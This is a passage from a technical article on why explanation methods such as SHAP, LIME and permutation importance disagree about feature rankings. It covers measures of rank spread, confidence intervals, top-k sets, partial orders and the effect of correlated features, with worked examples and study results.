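| | X, sample 1 | X, sample 2 | X, sample 3 | Y, sample 1 | Y, sample 2 | Y, sample 3 |
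|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LIME | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Features X and Y have the same nine ranks in a different arrangement, so each has a pooled median of 4 and an IQR of 3. The methods disagree about X, with median ranks from 2 to 7, but each method's rank for X varies by only one place across the samples. For Y, the methods' median ranks are close, at 4, 4 and 5, but each method's ranks vary by three to five places.

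Splitting the variance leads to the same conclusion. Differences between methods account for 93% of the variance in X's ranks but 1% in Y's, where differences between samples account for 93%. These percentages are rough because there are so few ranks. If the ranks were pure noise, differences between methods would still account for about a quarter of the variance on average.

More data would probably settle Y's rank but would not help with X, so the analyst should report X's three ranks separately. Running each method only once would have been especially misleading for Y. All three methods rank Y second or third on the first sample and sixth or seventh on the third, so an analyst using either sample alone would have seen a very small IQR.

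The main drawback of repeated runs is the computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to compute SHAP scores for 9,000 predictions under one configuration, so five runs would take about 120 hours. Using fewer rows in each run saves time but increases the sampling noise. Even two or three runs per method would reveal a problem as large as Y's.

### How large rerun noise can be

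*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows why it helps to measure this noise first. Patel trained a random forest to predict income from 12 census features and kept it fixed. Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands, and explained predictions for the same 120 people with SHAP and LIME. Patel also reran both methods on the original ages to see how much changing only the random seed would change the explanations.

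| Median rank correlation | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Original ages, two runs with different seeds | 0.997 | 0.944 |
| Exact ages compared with age bands, lowest of six versions | 0.979 | 0.986 |

For LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than altering the feature did. With 12 features, a correlation of 0.986 corresponds to two swaps between neighbouring features, and 0.944 to two swaps between features two places apart. Without the reruns, an analyst could easily have concluded that the age bands had changed LIME's ranking, although the changes were no larger than its ordinary noise.

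We can conclude only that the age bands had a small effect on LIME's ranking compared with the variation between runs. This does not show that the bands make LIME more stable, because Patel used the same random seeds to compare exact ages with age bands but different seeds for the reruns. Sharing seeds removes much of the noise from the first comparison.

Scores can also change while the ranks stay stable. SHAP's score for age typically changed 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between reruns, although the top three features usually stayed the same. LIME's score for age changed by more than its rerun noise in only two of the six versions. An analyst who cares about how much a feature contributes should therefore measure the spread of both the scores and the ranks.

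### Other measures of spread for one feature

The range is the distance between the best and worst ranks that the methods give a feature. It captures every method that differs from the rest, but one unusual method can determine its value, and adding methods can never make it smaller. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean rank and gives extra weight to distant ranks.

A third option is the ordinal consensus score, which Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez use in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*. It is close to 1 when the rankings agree on a feature. It can also distinguish two kinds of disagreement, because it is about 0.5 when the feature's ranks spread evenly over the list and close to 0 when they split between the two ends.

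The sociologist Robert Leik published a formula with these properties in 1966. For ranks, it amounts to doubling the average distance from the median, dividing by the number of features minus one, and subtracting the result from 1. B's distances from its median add up to 18, so the average is 18 ÷ 7 = 2.57, and the score is 1 − 2 × 2.57 ÷ 7 = 0.27. The table compares B with A and with an invented feature that six methods rank first and one ranks last.

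| Feature | Ranks | IQR | Range | Standard deviation | Ordinal consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| One dissenter | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 0 | 7 | 2.45 | 0.71 |
| B | 1, 2, 2, 2, 7, 8, 8 | 5.5 | 7 | 2.96 | 0.27 |

The IQR cannot distinguish between the first two features, and the range cannot distinguish between the last two. The standard deviation and ordinal consensus put all three in a sensible order. With seven methods, however, printing the ranks themselves is just as easy.

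Schulz and colleagues applied the score to repeated runs of LIME on images divided into eight regions. Using more altered copies of the image in each run increased the consensus. Adding more runs made their measures of overall agreement steadier but did not increase the consensus.

### Kendall's W for the whole ranking

Kendall's W measures how well several complete rankings agree. The analyst adds up each feature's ranks, then sums the squared differences between these totals and their average to get S. For m methods and n features, W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n)). W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every feature has the same total.

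In the example, the totals run from 8 for A to 52 for H, with an average of 31.5. S is 1,416, so W = 12 × 1,416 ÷ (49 × 504) = 0.69. If the analyst removes B and ranks the other seven features again, W rises to 0.90. A single W therefore cannot show whether the methods disagree a little about every feature or a lot about one, so it cannot replace a separate spread for each feature.

The average W for m random rankings is 1/m, not 0, which gives 0.14 for seven methods and 0.01 for 100 rankings. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) used W to compare SHAP rankings from models that identify which object caused a car's action. The mean W was 0.32 for 100 tree-based models and 0.07 for 32 neural networks, and the models within each group had similar accuracy. The chance value for 32 rankings is 0.03, so the neural networks agreed only slightly more than random rankings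 would.

For correct predictions alone, the means rose to 0.40 and 0.14. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the tree-based models reason more consistently when they are right. Part of the increase may simply be due to W comparing fewer rankings when only some of the models are right about a scene, which raises its chance value.

In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested several measures of spread on repeated runs of the same method. They preferred W because its values stay between 0 and 1, vary enough to be useful, and correlate strongly with the other measures. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, LIME's W was 0.84, but its rank agreement, the average share of features in exactly the same position in two runs, was only one half. These figures can both be correct because W remains high when features shift only slightly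 in rank, while rank agreement counts only exact matches. Feature agreement for the top eight was perfect even for random scores, because the dataset has only eight features.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini developed real confidence intervals for feature ranks. Their intervals show which ranks a feature could have if the analyst applied the same method to the same model with unlimited data. The calculation has four steps:

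1. Record every feature's score on each row of the data, such as its absolute SHAP score, instead of only the average.
2. For each pair of features, use a paired t-test to check whether one has a higher average score than sampling error could explain.
3. Make the tests stricter to allow for their number, since eight features already form 28 pairs.
4. Count the clear results. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that clearly score higher. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that clearly score lower.

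If a feature is one of eight, and two others clearly score higher and three clearly score lower, its interval runs from rank 3 to rank 5. Features that the tests cannot separate get overlapping intervals. In one dataset with 118 features, 31 had a score of zero, so each of their intervals covered the bottom 31 ranks.

The intervals are simultaneous, meaning that at the 90% level, they all contain their features' true ranks in at least 90% of samples. Simultaneous coverage matters because people usually look at the ranking first and then focus on the top features. The guarantee assumes that the rows are independent draws from the population of interest and that the t-tests are accurate. A few extremely large scores can make the t-tests inaccurate. In most simulations, the intervals covered all the true ranks nearly 100% of the time, so they are wider than necessary. Simpler intervals, taken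 directly from the ranks in resampled data, sometimes missed the true ranks too often.

Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to retrained models, using one set of importance scores per model instead of one per row. The guarantee would not hold with one set per explanation method, because the methods are not a random sample. They leave differences between methods to future research.

A rank interval for one method therefore doesn't measure disagreement between methods. With enough data, SHAP's interval for wind in the heating model would shrink to the single rank 1, and so would permutation importance's interval for cold. Each ranking would be certain, but the two methods would still rank different features first. An analyst who wants to show both the uncertainty within each method and the disagreement between methods can plot the methods' intervals side by side.

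### How well one run separates two features

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ask how far an analyst can trust the order of features when a method's scores vary from run to run. They explained each prediction 50 times with the same method and estimated the distribution of each feature's scores. The separability of two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area where their distributions overlap to the total area the two cover. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

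If both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation, separability depends only on the gap between their averages. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.55, a gap of two gives 0.81 and a gap of four gives 0.98. Features with nearly equal scores therefore have low separability, while the IQR would show only that their ranks vary. Conti and colleagues also define k-stability, the largest k for which every pair among the top k features meets a separability threshold chosen by the analyst.

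Separability describes the noise in a single run, so running the method more often does not increase it. The intervals of Neuhof and Benjamini describe an average, so they narrow with more data. The scores of two features can overlap heavily even when their average order is clear.

In tests on 50 predictions from each of four datasets, SHAP usually separated features better than LIME. On two of the datasets, its separability was always 1 because its scores were practically identical in every run. A separability of 1 rules out noise from the random seed, but the ranking could still be wrong or differ from every other method's.

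## Reporting a top-k set instead of an exact order

Methods may agree on which features rank highest even when they disagree on the order. In Part 1 of their study, Flora and colleagues compared the top ten features from every pair of methods. On average, two methods shared 6 of their top 10 features but agreed on the ranks of only 2 or 3, even though ranks one place apart counted as agreement. They therefore advise paying less attention to exact ranks and more to the group at the top.

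### Comparing the agreement with chance

Two random top-k sets from a model with p features share k²/p features on average, because each feature in the first set has a k in p chance of being in the second. Random rankings also agree on some ranks. If two top tens match on a feature when they place it at most one place apart, random rankings match on 28/p features on average. This is because 28 of the 100 ways to pair a place in one top ten with a place in the other are at most one place apart, and each pair has a 1 in p chance of containing the same feature.

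| Average for two methods | Chance, 113 features (storms) | Chance, 30 features (roads) | Observed over all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features shared in the top ten | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Features ranked at most one place apart | 0.25 | 0.9 | 2–3 |

Sharing six of the top ten features is strong evidence of agreement for the storm models, because fewer than 2 in 100,000 pairs of random rankings would share that many. For the road model, about 4 in 100 would. The same overlap is much weaker evidence when the full list of features is short, so reports should always include the size of that list.

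Both kinds of agreement are well above chance, so the table alone doesn't show that order is less reliable than membership. A better comparison looks only at the order of the six shared features. If these were placed at random in each top ten, each would have a 28% chance of its two ranks differing by at most one, which gives an expected 1.7 matches. The actual number was 2 or 3, so the two methods agreed on the positions of their shared features only a little better than chance.

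### Why membership can be stable when order is not

Suppose that one method gives five features scores of 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.05 and 0.04, and that another method's scores, on the same scale, may each differ from these by up to 0.02. The first three features can then appear in any order, because their scores are so close. But none of their scores can fall below 0.26, and neither of the other two can rise above 0.07, so the gap is large enough that the top three always consists of the same features.

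How well a top-k set protects against uncertainty in the order depends on the choice of k. The set is less stable when the gap between its last member and the first feature outside it is small. With the same scores, any two of the first three features could form the top two, and the fourth and fifth could swap places, which would change the top four.

An ordered top ten from 113 features implies 45 comparisons among its members and another 1,030 between members and the features left out. Reporting the ten as an unordered set drops only the 45. This helps when the close comparisons are within the set, but does little when the tenth and eleventh features are nearly equal.

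This may partly explain why Flora and colleagues found high agreement on the top ten for the road model and only modest agreement for the storm models. A top ten fits the road model almost exactly, because about ten features account for most of its performance, but in the storm models it includes only part of a group of about 30 useful features. The agreement expected by chance is also higher for the road model, which must account for some of the difference.

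Exact ranks agreed better for severe wind and frozen roads than for tornadoes and hail. Flora and colleagues connect this to weaker interactions between features in the wind and road models. When a feature's effect depends little on the other features, differences in how the methods treat those other features change its rank less.

### How stable the top features are in newer studies

Research from 2026 shows that a short list of top features can also be unstable. These studies test whether reporting which features are in the top k is generally safer than reporting their exact order. They repeat one explanation method or change the model, so they don't measure disagreement between methods.

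Hwang and colleagues use the term "explanation multiplicity" for cases in which rerunning the same method gives different valid explanations of one prediction. In their opening example, a model rejects a loan application. One SHAP run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the top three features. A second run, on the same model and applicant, ranks three different features highest, namely savings, checking account status and credit history.

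On the credit dataset from the previous section, reruns often changed the top three. Much of this could come from swaps between third and fourth place, which don't affect the top feature, so Hwang and colleagues checked the top feature separately for one type of neural network. It differed in 42.9% of comparisons when they used ordinary random sampling and in 32.0% when they used a more careful sampling method. On two smaller datasets, the feature that led on average ranked first in 96–97% of runs. Shortening the list to a single feature therefore gives a stable result on some datasets but not on others.

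On the credit dataset, explanations sometimes varied more for confident predictions (those with a probability above 90% or below 10%) than for uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest this happens because the scores in these cases are small and close together.

Changing the model can have a larger effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares four tree-based models and a logistic regression, all trained on each of 24 datasets. The models' average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83%. For cases in which all five models made the same prediction, the paper compares their SHAP rankings two models at a time. In 76.8% of these comparisons, the top-three sets differed by at least one feature, and in 8.0% they had no feature in common.

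The 76.8% covers all ten possible pairs of models, six of which consist of two tree-based models. The figure was 87.6% for the four pairs that matched a tree-based model with logistic regression, which implies about 70% for the other six. Even similar models therefore usually disagreed about at least one of the three features.

However, requiring two sets to match exactly is a demanding standard. Two random top threes from ten features would be identical only once in 120 tries and would have nothing in common 29% of the time. Here, the sets were identical in 23% of comparisons and had no overlap in 8%, which is much more agreement than chance would produce. The top three was therefore informative, but other models often gave a different set.

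Differences between top-k sets can matter to the people a model classifies. A tree-based model and logistic regression predicted the same income class for each of 200 people in a census dataset, but their three most important features differed for 99.5% of them. The tree-based model mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression mostly relied on education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana points out that an auditor looking for sex discrimination would find a warning sign in the logistic regression explanation but not in the other.

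The freight study from the previous section compares the stability of whole rankings with that of top fives. Balfaqih and Arief measured the top fives with the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. It gives lower scores than feature agreement when the sets partly overlap. Two top fives that share four features score 0.67, compared with 0.8 for feature agreement.

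| Comparison of top fives | Jaccard similarity | Features shared, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, retrained | 0.80 | More than 4 of 5 |
| Random forest, retrained | 0.76 | More than 4 of 5 |
| Least stable neural network, retrained | 0.38 | Fewer than 3 of 5 |
| Different models, average | 0.44 | 3 of 5 |
| Different models, least similar pair | 0.11 | 1 of 5 |

An analyst would have preferred logistic regression when judging stability by the whole ranking, but a tree-based model when judging it by the leading features. The stability measure should therefore match what the analyst plans to report. Neither a high correlation over all 47 features nor a stable top five is evidence for the other.

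Most of these results concern single predictions, and only the freight study uses global scores. Averaging over many predictions should reduce the noise between runs, but it can't remove a real difference between two models. The best direct evidence for reporting sets when explanation methods disagree is still the comparison by Flora and colleagues, which covers only four models, all from weather research.

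### Choosing k

The scores are a better basis for choosing k, the number of features in the set, than familiarity, which is often why people choose 3, 5 or 10. The analyst can plot each method's scores from highest to lowest and look for a large drop. This has to happen before ranking, because ranks hide the sizes of the gaps. If several methods show a drop after the same number of features, that number is a good k. If the scores decline smoothly, every cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the features near it will be open to dispute.

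The analyst can also check how much the chosen features matter to the model. Balfaqih and Arief replaced the top k features with their average values, for k from 0 to 10, and recorded how much the predictions changed. Replacing SHAP's top five changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features. Plotting the change against k shows where additional features stop making much difference.

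The next step is to vary k and count how many methods include each feature in their top k. The table shows these counts for the eight-feature example. Its last column gives the agreement above chance as a percentage of the maximum possible agreement above chance. For k = 5, two methods share 4.33 features on average and would share 3.13 by chance, so the percentage is 1.21 ÷ 1.88, or 64%.

| k | Number of methods that include each feature | Average features shared | Expected by chance | Agreement above chance |
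|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 6, B 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 67% |
| 2 | A 7, B 4, D 2, C 1 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 56% |
| 3 | A 7, B 4, C 4, D 4, E 2 | 1.90 | 1.13 | 42% |
| 4 | A 7, C 6, D 6, E 5, B 4 | 3.19 | 2.00 | 60% |
| 5 | A 7, C 7, D 7, E 7, B 4, F 2, G 1 | 4.33 | 3.13 | 64% |
| 6 | A 7, C 7, D 7, E 7, F 6, B 4, G 3, H 1 | 5.14 | 4.50 | 43% |

A top three would be a poor choice here, because B, C and D each have four votes for the two places beside A. A top five works much better, because all seven methods include A, C, D and E and disagree only on the fifth feature. Agreement does not fall steadily as the list gets longer, so an analyst who tried only k = 3 would underestimate how much the methods agree.

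Conti and colleagues found the same pattern in repeated LIME runs. They called a top-k group separable if the score distribution of every feature inside it was clearly separated from that of every feature outside it (a separability of at least 0.9). On a dataset about customers who cancel a service, the top six features formed a separable group for about 60% of predictions, but the top four did for only about 30%. When scores overlap throughout a ranking, no choice of k gives a separable group. On a dataset about mobile phones, few groups of any size were separable.

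Trying many values of k and reporting the one with the best agreement makes the result look better than it is. The analyst should choose the rule for setting k in advance, such as cutting the list at the largest drop in scores between the third and tenth features. Rank-biased overlap, one of the measures that Hwang and colleagues used, avoids a single k. It takes the share of features that two rankings have in common in the top one, top two, top three and so on, and averages these shares with more weight on the shorter lists. This is useful for comparing two rankings, but a reader who wants a list of features still needs a cut-off.

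### When the median and the count disagree

For k = 4, the median and the count give different sets. Sorting by median rank selects A, B, C and D. Counting how many methods place each feature in their top four selects A, C, D and E, because five methods include E and only four include B.

B has the better median rank because a bare majority of methods rank it first or second. The count doesn't reflect how high a feature ranks inside the top four or how far it falls outside. The two methods that leave out E both rank it fifth, whereas the three that leave out B rank it seventh or eighth. E is the better fourth choice for someone who wants features that most methods would accept, but B is better for someone who must not overlook a feature that might be the most important.

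With seven methods, a feature has a median rank of 4 or better exactly when at least four methods place it in their top four. Five features meet this condition, including E, whose median is 4. The analyst excludes E only by limiting the list to exactly four features. Listing all five, with the number of methods that place each in their top four, avoids the problem.

Closely related methods distort counts as they do medians, so the earlier advice on grouping and weighting methods applies here too.

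### Tiers

An analyst can report part of the order by sorting features into tiers, ranking the tiers, and leaving the features within each tier unordered. A top-k set is the simplest case, with one tier for the set and another for all other features.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* includes an example from a decision tree for diabetes. The bounds show how far each SHAP score could move if two more patients with unknown diagnoses joined the data in the tree's leaves. For one patient predicted not to have diabetes, the sizes of the three largest scores had these bounds:

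| Feature | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.122 | 0.135 |
| Age | 0.053 | 0.073 |

The ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so either feature could come first, but both lie far above the range for age. The patient's doctor can rely on these two being the main factors, but not on their order. For a second patient, predicted to have diabetes, glucose scored between 0.334 and 0.365 and no other feature exceeded 0.114, so glucose was certain to rank first.

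Comparing bounds in this way is conservative, because glucose may reach its lowest score only when body mass index also scores low, in which case the two would never swap. Calculating bounds for the difference between two features' scores would determine the order of more pairs. The same calculation can also measure how much uncertainty a top-k set can withstand. The analyst adds hypothetical patients until the set could change, and counts how many were needed.

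These bounds apply to one method and one tree. An analyst can build tiers from several explanation methods by using the comparisons on which all the methods agree. In the eight-feature example, A is in the first tier, C, D and E are in the second, and F, G and H are in the third. B doesn't fit into any tier, and forcing it into the second would hide the most important disagreement in the data.

### Partial orders

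A partial order handles features like B by leaving some pairs unordered. In a diagram, an arrow connects two features only if every ranking puts the same one higher, so B would have no arrows.

An experiment in *Partial Order in Chaos* shows how an exact order can mislead. The researchers trained five neural networks on data generated from a formula that treats two features, x1 and x2, identically. For one input where x1 and x2 were equal, four networks gave x2 the higher SHAP score and one gave it to x1. The mean rank puts x2 first, and the ordinal consensus score for each feature is 0.87, which looks like strong agreement. But the network that scored x1 higher was the second most accurate of the five, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either feature. The partial order leaves x1 and x2 unordered and places both above x3, as all five networks did.

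The researchers also proved that a partial order built this way never contradicts a ranking by the networks' average ranks. The same holds for the median. If every method ranks feature A above feature B, then A's best rank is better than B's best, A's second-best rank is better than B's second-best, and so on down to the middle rank. An analyst can therefore print a median ranking with the partial order to show which parts of the ranking every method supports.

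Requiring unanimity means that a single bad method can remove any arrow. An eighth method that ranked the features in reverse, from H to A, would erase most of the agreement in the example. *Partial Order in Chaos* addresses the same problem for models by setting a limit on their error. A higher limit admits more models and leaves fewer statements on which they all agree. For house prices between about $50,000 and $500,000, the paper allows $200 of additional error, a limit chosen so that raising it slightly would remove few further statements.

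Explanation methods have no equally natural limit, because there is no agreed measure of their error. An analyst might instead accept any comparison that six of the seven methods support, but the accepted comparisons can then be inconsistent. If six methods rank X above Y and six rank Y above Z, only five are certain to rank X above Z. The diagram could therefore have arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z even though too few methods rank X above Z. Requiring unanimity among a few carefully chosen methods avoids this problem, so it is preferable to requiring a large majority of many.

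### Guaranteeing a set or an order against sampling error

Agreement between methods means little if each method's top features would change in a second run. The rank intervals from the previous section address this instability for a whole ranking. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) developed tests that focus on the top features. The tests require scores computed from random samples and normally distributed around their true values, which is approximately true of many versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance.

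The test for an order works from the top down:

1. Check whether the highest-scoring feature clearly beats every other feature.
2. If it does, check whether the second feature clearly beats every feature below it.
3. Continue until a feature fails. The places above it form the verified order.

To test a top-k set, the analyst must fix k in advance, then compare each feature inside the set with each feature outside it, ignoring the order inside. The set is approved only if every comparison passes at the 5% level, so the procedure has at most a 5% chance of approving a wrong set.

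When the feature with the closest score is also the hardest to distinguish, each check divides the gap between the two scores by its standard error. The result must exceed 1.96 at the 5% level, so the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. If single samples of both scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 needs about 190 samples per feature and a gap of 0.01 needs about 19,000. Ordering two nearly equal features can therefore take a hundred times as many samples as separating both of them from a weaker one.

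Goldwasser and Hooker could verify only a few places in the feature rankings when they explained 30 predictions of a neural network on a German credit dataset with 20 features. For more than a quarter of the predictions, they could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level. A typical SHAP run gave one verified place, and the best gave six.

They also developed two procedures that keep sampling until the top features pass. Repeating an ordinary test after each new batch would not be valid, because one of the many attempts might pass by luck. One procedure uses a stricter test that remains valid however often it is repeated. Within its sampling budget, it verified top-five sets on all five datasets at the 10% level, but did not verify a complete top-five order on any of them. The other procedure discards the scores of any pair that fails and draws new samples for only those two features.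 It verified both sets and orders, because it draws most of its samples for the closest pairs.

Like rank intervals, these guarantees cover only the sampling noise within one method. An analyst who combines methods can first verify each method's top-k set and then count how many sets include each feature. If a feature's membership in one set is unclear, the analyst should count it as undecided for that method.

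### When an exact order is still necessary

A top-k set isn't enough for some decisions. An engineer who can afford to maintain only one sensor needs to know which feature comes first. A laboratory that tests candidate genes one at a time, and may run out of money at any point, needs to know what order to test them in. A researcher who wants to claim that one feature matters more than another needs the order of only those two.

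For these decisions, the analyst should usually choose the one explanation method that measures what the decision depends on, rather than a combined ranking. The engineer, for example, uses backward single-pass permutation to decide which sensor to remove. The analyst should then check whether the gap between the competing features is larger than the sampling error, and draw more samples if it isn't. If the other methods disagree, that can still show that the answer depends on the definition of importance.

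If the gap is real but tiny, knowing the correct order may not matter much. Two sensors whose scores differ by 1% are practically interchangeable, and the engineer can choose by price or reliability. *Partial Order in Chaos* similarly suggests that people use their subject knowledge to choose between features that the models can't order.

In the eight-feature example, four methods rank B above C and three rank it below. B's ranks vary too widely for the two features to count as interchangeable, so anyone choosing between them must find out how the four methods differ from the three.

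## When correlated features cause the spread

A feature like B, which some methods rank near the top and others near the bottom, often shares information with other features. When two features carry the same information, an explanation method can assign importance to one of them, split it between them, or assign none to either. Each result follows from a reasonable definition of importance, so ranks can differ widely even when every method works as intended.

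### How methods divide credit between near-copies

In this example, a building again has two identical thermometers and a wind gauge. Cold and wind are each +1 or −1, as in the heating example, but real demand is now 6 × cold + 4 × wind. A linear model can give the thermometers any two weights that add up to 6 without changing its predictions, so the weights depend on the training procedure.

Many procedures add a penalty for large weights. A ridge (L2) penalty grows with the square of each weight, so for two nearly identical features it favours weights of 3 and 3 over 6 and 0. A lasso (L1) penalty grows in proportion to the absolute value of each weight. It tends to keep the feature that predicts slightly better and set the other's weight to zero.

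The table shows the scores of thermometer 1, thermometer 2 and the wind gauge, in that order.

| Method | Ridge model (weights 3, 3, 4) | Lasso model (weights 6, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 3, 3, 4 | 6, 0, 4 |
| SHAP, marginal removal | 3, 3, 4 | 6, 0, 4 |
| SHAP, conditional removal | 3, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Backward single-pass permutation | 18, 18, 32 | 72, 0, 32 |
| Forward single-pass permutation | 36, 36, 32 | 72, 0, 32 |
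| Conditional permutation | 0, 0, 32 | 0, 0, 32 |

In the ridge model, the two permutation methods rank different features first. Shuffling one thermometer adds only 18 to the error, because the other still supplies half the response to cold. Shuffling both together would add 72. The forward method starts with everything shuffled, so restoring one thermometer removes 36 from the error. Restoring the other would then remove only 18 more.

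Conditional permutation shuffles a thermometer's readings only among days when the other thermometer showed the same value. Since the two always match, the shuffle changes nothing and both score zero. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them, even in the lasso model, which uses only one, because the other's reading is enough to know the value the model uses.

Adding ten independent features, each with a weight of 1, to the lasso model shows the effect on the IQR. When all 13 features are ranked by coefficients, backward single-pass permutation, conditional SHAP and conditional permutation, thermometer 1 gets ranks of 1, 1, 2.5 and 12.5, and thermometer 2 gets 13, 13, 2.5 and 12.5. With linear interpolation, their IQRs are 4 and 3. The wind gauge, which doesn't overlap with any other feature, has an IQR of 1.

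In Part 1 of their study, Flora and colleagues describe a similar problem in the hail model. Backward single-pass permutation may rank the length of the storm track above updraft speed only because updraft speed overlaps with other measures of storm intensity.

Correlation does less harm when features are strong predictors. In Part 2, Flora and colleagues report that the road features' average correlation with each other was 0.20, about the same as their average correlation with the outcome (0.19). In the storm datasets, the average correlation between features was 0.22, but their average correlation with the outcome was only 0.10 to 0.12. The researchers think this difference helps explain why backward single-pass permutation did especially well on the road data in the faithfulness test.

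### The reflectivity feature in the hail model

The clearest real example is the hail model's reflectivity feature, which measures how strongly rain and hail 3 to 5 kilometres up reflect radar. Its median rank was 1, but it ranked near the bottom under forward permutation because the model had learned the wrong direction for its effect and used it to offset correlated features.

One of those features is composite reflectivity (the strongest signal at any height), and the model had learned a much better relationship for it. Flora and colleagues explain that a regression model can learn opposite effects for two closely correlated features, and that the effect it learns for the stronger predictor is usually the correct one.

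A wrong sign can improve predictions. Suppose hail and rain are independent and each is +1 or −1. Composite reflectivity equals 2 × hail + rain, and mid-level reflectivity equals hail + rain. On its own, mid-level reflectivity rises with hail, but the model that predicts hail perfectly subtracts it from composite reflectivity, which cancels the rain.

Shuffling mid-level reflectivity raises this model's mean squared error from 0 to 4, so backward permutation ranks it as important. When composite reflectivity is shuffled too, the error is 8. Restoring only composite reflectivity lowers the error to 4, but restoring only mid-level reflectivity raises it to 10, because the model then subtracts real mid-level values from shuffled composite values. Forward permutation would therefore rank mid-level reflectivity below a feature the model ignores.

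Both results are correct. This input is one of the most important features for someone worried about the existing hail model losing it, but not for a forecaster looking for signs of hail, since a retrained model did nearly as well without it.

### Removing correlated features and retraining

That retrained model came from an experiment on all four datasets. Flora and colleagues first removed features by hand. In the storm data, many averages over the storm's area had correlations of 0.7 or more with measures of its peak intensity, so they dropped the averages. In the road data, they dropped many radiation features correlated with temperature. They then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, kept only the features with non-zero weights, and trained new models on those.

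Performance stayed about the same. The weighted average of the top ten features' IQRs fell more than tenfold for the hail model and two- to threefold for the other models.

| Model | Features before | Features after | List shorter by a factor of | Spread smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hail | 113 | 31 | 3.6 | 10.7 (from 30.14 to 2.82) |
| Severe wind | 113 | 24 | 4.7 | 2–3 |
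| Tornado | 113 | 13 | 8.7 | 2–3 |
| Frozen roads | 30 | 11 | 2.7 | 2–3 |

Part of this improvement comes from having fewer possible ranks, as Flora and colleagues acknowledge. If the spread shrank in proportion to the number of features, it would fall by a factor of 3.8 when going from 113 features to about 30, and by a factor of 2.7 when going from 30 to 11. Only the hail result shows a clearly larger reduction than this.

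Proportional shrinking is only a rough standard, because it assumes the dropped features were distributed evenly through every ranking. If most were near the bottom, removing them would barely affect the top ten, and a reduction in spread by a factor of 2 or 3 would be a real improvement. A better test would delete the dropped features from the original rankings, renumber the rest, and compute the spread again. Any further reduction in the new model would come from retraining.

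The hail result also depends heavily on a few features. Flora and colleagues attribute most of the result to more certain ranks for the top two, and the disputed reflectivity feature was no longer in the list. They also found that feature interactions weakened in the hail and tornado models, which may have helped the methods agree, but not in the other two models.

The smaller models also had different top features. The original tornado and wind models relied mostly on conditions near the ground, such as rotation in the lowest 2 kilometres and wind speed at 80 metres. The smaller ones relied more on peak values higher in the storm, such as hail size and composite reflectivity. Some of this change was inevitable because the researchers had removed the area averages by hand. The narrower IQRs therefore describe the new models and don't establish which features matter in the original ones.

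### Why retrained models may not share one order

Even after such a reduction, some correlated features usually remain, and a retrained model may use them differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of such features cannot have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
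- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in a definite order, without ties.

"Faithful" here means only that the ranking matches the scores, whether or not the scores describe the model well.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first feature scores higher and another in which the second does. The lasso model is an example, since training on slightly different data could give the thermometers weights of 0 and 6 instead of 6 and 0.

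The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one thermometer first, say thermometer 1, and a stable ranking must put it first for both models. But the second model gives thermometer 2 the higher score, so a faithful ranking must put thermometer 2 first. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean.

Correlated features do not always change order. In 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, did so in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In 52 of 77 public datasets, at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in the less common order in more than 10% of 20 retrained models.

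The type of model affects how unevenly it divides credit between near-copies. Lasso can give one feature all the credit, while a random forest with many trees divides it almost equally. For gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, an idealised formula predicts that the leading feature's score will be 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. The predicted ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. The measured ratio of split counts was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula is only a rough guide.

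The theorem concerns one explanation method applied to many models, whereas the median rank usually combines many methods applied to one model. The theorem therefore does not rule out a correct order for that model. In the lasso model, coefficients, marginal SHAP and both single-pass permutation methods all rank thermometer 1 above thermometer 2, so an analyst who ran those four would find an IQR of zero for both thermometers. Retraining the model could still reverse the order. Agreement on the order of near-identical features can therefore support a claim about the model being explained, but not about which feature matters more in the data.

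### The available remedies

| Remedy | Best use | Main cost |
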